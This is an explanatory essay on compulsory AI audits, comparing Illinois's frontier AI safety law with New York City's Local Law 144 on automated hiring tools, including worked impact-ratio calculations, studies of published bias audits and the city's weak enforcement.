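Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, goes further, but only for the largest developers. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts it with the California and New York laws, which rely on documents that developers write about themselves.

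The Act's main duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 calculations, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Each must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of damage, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. The framework must also cover risks from the developer's internal use of its models, according to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. The Act would not cover a loan tool that wrongly refused half a million people.

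From 2028, a developer must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act, assesses its internal controls, explains every deviation and recommends improvements. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send it to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

The developer writes the framework, so it also writes many of the auditor's criteria, much as under the White House accord. The fines are small for companies of this size. A first violation carries a fine of up to $1 million and each later one up to $3 million, or at most 0.2 and 0.6 per cent of revenue for the smallest company covered. Companies may worry more about a published report that lists their failures than about the fines.

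The law could still affect developers everywhere in the United States. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three states' similar laws as a de facto national standard, because developers offer the same models nationwide. Dougherty (2026) reports that lawmakers estimate the three states make up about 40 per cent of the American AI market.

### What New York City requires of employers

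New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023, after two delays. It covers automated tools that employers use to choose candidates for jobs or promotion, and it has produced several years of audits. The law places duties on the employers, although most of them lease the tools from suppliers that it does not cover.

An employer may not use such a tool unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a right to opt out by asking for another selection process, but *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) points out that the employer need not offer one unless a different law requires it, for instance for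 a disabled candidate.

The auditor must compare results by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If the tool selects people, the auditor calculates the share of each group that it selects. If it gives scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the highest rate of any group to get an impact ratio.

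Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. An employer whose tool selects women at half the rate of men complies if it publishes that figure and meets the law's other requirements. That ratio is below the federal 80 per cent guideline, and other laws still forbid discrimination, but the city's law does not require the employer to explain a low ratio or act on it. Its drafters seem to have hoped that publicity would be enough, because candidates could avoid unfair employers and employers would want fairer tools.

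### One impact ratio, worked through

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues give an example in *Auditing the Audits*. A hundred men and a hundred women apply for a job, and the tool selects 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8, just high enough to meet the federal guideline.

Many applicants do not state their sex or race. The law lets the auditor leave them out of the calculation, as long as the audit reports how many there were. Suppose that 30 more people applied and nobody knows their sex. Gerchick and colleagues calculate how much difference such people could make by assuming that they all belong to one group. If *s* members of that group were selected out of *n*, and *x* people are unknown, then:

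*s* ÷ (*n* + *x*) ≤ the group's selection rate ≤ (*s* + *x*) ÷ (*n* + *x*)

If all 30 were women and the tool selected none of them, the women's rate would be 40 ÷ 130, or 0.308. If it selected all of them, the rate would be 70 ÷ 130, or 0.538. Dividing by the men's rate of 0.5 gives impact ratios of 0.62 and 1.08. A tool with a published ratio of 0.8 could therefore be putting women at a serious disadvantage or giving them a slight advantage.

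The 30 were probably not all women. If half of them were, the same method would give a range of 0.70 to 0.96. But the method keeps the men's rate fixed at 0.5, although some of the 30 may be men. If they could be any mixture of men and women, the full range is slightly wider, from 0.61 to 1.10.

The range here would hardly narrow if the auditor used the method Gerchick and colleagues suggest, which is to calculate how often the tool selected people who did not state their sex. Even if the auditor knew that the tool had selected 12 of the 30, all 12 could be men or all 12 could be women, and the range would still run from about 0.61 to 1.10. Persuading more applicants to state their sex would help more.

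The ratio would be imprecise even if everybody had answered. With only 100 people in each group, the 95 per cent confidence interval for a measured ratio of 0.8 runs from about 0.59 to 1.09.

### Why so few employers published an audit

About five months after enforcement began, 155 students working with Wright and colleagues searched 391 employers' websites as if they were looking for jobs. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13.

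The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used a covered tool. Others may have been waiting for an auditor, or may have emailed their notices to candidates instead of posting them. Some may never have heard of the law, or may have commissioned an audit and decided not to publish it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer needed one. If one in ten of those 373 employers had used a covered tool without publishing an audit, about 37 would have broken the law, twice as many as published audits.

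The uncertainty comes largely from the city's definition of a covered tool. A tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule another conclusion, such as a recruiter's. An employer that gives a tool's score 40 per cent of the weight in its decisions, and interviews and experience 30 per cent each, would need an audit. Another employer could use the same tool without an audit if it gave the score 30 per cent and interviews 40 per cent.

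Each employer decides for itself which description fits. Its written policy may not match what recruiters do. If they nearly always interview the people with the highest scores, the tool's scores may determine the outcome, whatever weight the policy gives them. An auditor could check this from the records, but an employer that has decided the law doesn't cover it doesn't have to hire one.

Employers also have financial reasons not to publish an audit. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and note that a discrimination case can cost much more. A published audit with a low ratio might help somebody bring such a case. Suppose an audit costs $20,000 and publishing it adds a 1 per cent chance of losing $5 million in court. Complying then has an expected cost of $70,000, so an employer that cared only about money would comply only if it thought the chance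 of paying the maximum fine was at least 13 per cent.

### What the published audits contained

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. Because the city kept no central collection, they searched employers' careers pages, privacy policies and auditors' websites. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool used for one kind of job. These included audits for about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, America's largest companies by revenue. According to an industry report they cite, more than 98 per cent of those companies use software to track applicants. This software often includes AI, although much of it may fall outside the law.

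In 53 per cent of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together. In the earlier study by Wright and colleagues, 96 per cent of the ratios in 13 distinct reports were above 0.8. The two findings are compatible because a full audit can contain more than 20 ratios. If each of 20 ratios independently had a 4 per cent chance of being below 0.8, 56 per cent of audits would contain at least one low ratio. A single low ratio is weak evidence of discrimination, especially for a small group, but it is a good reason to look more closely.

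Missing information makes the ratios much less reliable. In 83 per cent of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants, and in several audits these applicants far outnumbered the rest. Gerchick and colleagues applied their bounds wherever an audit gave the number of these applicants. If all of them belonged to the group in question, 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. If they had the same mix of sexes and races as the known applicants, 28 per cent could have been. These percentages reflect how little the audits established and do not measure how many tools were unfair.

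The law also lets auditors use invented "test data" when there is too little real data. About 16 per cent of the reports used such data, and at least one auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores put about half of each group above the median, so every impact ratio will be close to 1 and the audit provides no evidence about whether the real tool is biased.

Real data can also mislead, because the law lets an auditor pool records from several employers that use the same tool. An employer can therefore publish an audit that covers few or none of its own applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found apparently identical results in reports that four employers had posted on tools from HireVue, a hiring-software supplier. The law may well allow this, but a candidate at one of those companies cannot tell how the tool treated its applicants.

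For tools that give scores, using the median causes another problem, because employers rarely interview everybody in the top half. In the earlier example of two bell curves, a cut-off that passed only the top 2 per cent of men gave women a ratio of 0.78. At the median, with equal numbers of men and women, the ratio would be about 0.92, which looks fine. The published audit would be correct about the median but would miss the disadvantage women faced at the higher cut-off.

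The law sets no pass mark, but some companies presented their audits as if their tools had passed a test. One supplier claimed its audit had ensured that its screening features were free of bias, but the public version did not give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" its standards even when it lacked demographic information for most of the applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. The auditor may never have failed one, or its clients may not have published the failures.

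Changes over time were also hard to follow. The law requires a new audit every year while an employer keeps using the tool, but the researchers could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some companies replaced the old report with the new one at the same web address, so candidates and journalists could no longer compare them.

### How the city enforced the law

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144. In December 2025 the State Comptroller published an audit of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and concluded that it was "ineffective".

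The department relied mainly on complaints, but when the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's information line, 75 per cent were misrouted and never reached the department, DLA Piper reports. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer supposedly breaking the law. A low number of complaints is therefore weak evidence of how many employers obeyed the law. Candidates would also struggle to know when to complain, since an employer that ignores the law may never tell them that it uses a tool.

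The department had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. State auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, including doubts about some auditors' independence and the data they had used. The department had not followed its own formal procedure for these reviews or consulted the city's technology office. Some of the state's 17 potential violations might disappear on closer examination, but that would not easily explain such a large difference.

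The choice of companies may matter even more, because all 32 came from Cornell University and American Civil Liberties Union lists of employers that had already published audits. The review could therefore find mistakes in those audits, but not employers that used a covered tool without publishing an audit.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. The first point is weak because the department had hardly looked. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It agreed to handle complaints better, consult technical experts and ask employers to demonstrate their tools. But it declined to study why it received so few complaints, to create a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to investigate fully the potential violations the state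 had found. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting Group, which carries out audits under the law and would gain from stricter enforcement. However, their account of the main findings agrees with DLA Piper's.

The department may have become stricter since then. Sam Levine, who took charge of it in January 2026, previously led consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) describes a settlement of more than $5 million with food delivery platforms and a judgment imposing more than $2.2 million in penalties on an employment agency. It mentions no case under Local Law 144, though it covers only the new leadership's first few months.

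The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that by autumn Levine's plans for AI emphasised enforcing existing laws. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has more money, more staff and a new research division, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees. If the department demanded records from even a few dozen employers that have published no audit, it would learn how many of them use covered tools, which nobody outside those companies knows.

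### Whether the idea failed or the law did

One reading of New York's experience is that whenever a law requires companies to buy audits, they look for the cheapest one that satisfies the rules, or for a reason not to need one. Many of the faults that Gerchick and colleagues found were in audits that followed the rules. Compulsory audits of online platforms in Europe have had similar trouble, as did those of factories in Gujarat under the original rules. A bad compulsory audit may also be worse than none. In 2023, journalists wrote that New York companies would have to prove that their hiring software was not sexist or racist, and a job candidate who believed them would have trusted the software too much.

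On the other reading, New York's problems come from particular choices that another legislature could avoid. The city let employers decide whether the law covered them, accepted random scores as data, used the median instead of employers' real cut-offs, and waited for complaints, which its information line then lost. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers register an audit with the regulator before using a tool, that the regulator keep every audit in one public place, and that auditors report how missing information could change the results. Gujarat also supports this reading, because audits there were already compulsory, and auditors reported much more honestly once the researchers changed how they were chosen, paid and checked.

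The second reading fits the evidence better. Most employers may never have had an audit, so New York hardly tested whether compulsory audits make hiring fairer. Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell whether the law has reduced discrimination, increased it or made it harder to monitor. The published audits were of some use, since more than half contained a low ratio that outsiders would probably not have seen otherwise.

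But a better law may be hard to pass. Gerchick and colleagues cite research finding that industry lobbying shaped the New York law's definition of which tools it covers. Lawmakers elsewhere will face the same pressure, including from employers who resist a stricter definition. Proposals for compulsory audits should therefore be judged on the version that is likely to pass.

It is also unclear whether a better law should include a pass mark. Without one, an employer can publish a very poor result and change nothing. With a fixed mark of 0.8, a tool that gave every applicant the same 50 per cent chance of selection would still fail by luck in about 12 per cent of comparisons of 100 men and 100 women. Employers might also adjust their tools until the ratio reached 0.8 and then stop looking for unfairness. A sensible compromise would require any employer with a ratio below 0.8 to investigate,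 publish an explanation and test the tool again on more applicants.

Illinois has avoided some of New York's mistakes. Computing power and revenue are easier to check than the weight a recruiter gives to a score, so developers will find it harder to claim that the law doesn't cover them. The state will also receive every audit report. But developers will still choose their auditors and write many of the criteria. If the first reports in 2028 are as uninformative as New York's, the main excuse can no longer be that employers decide whether the law applies to them, and the case against compulsory audits will be stronger.
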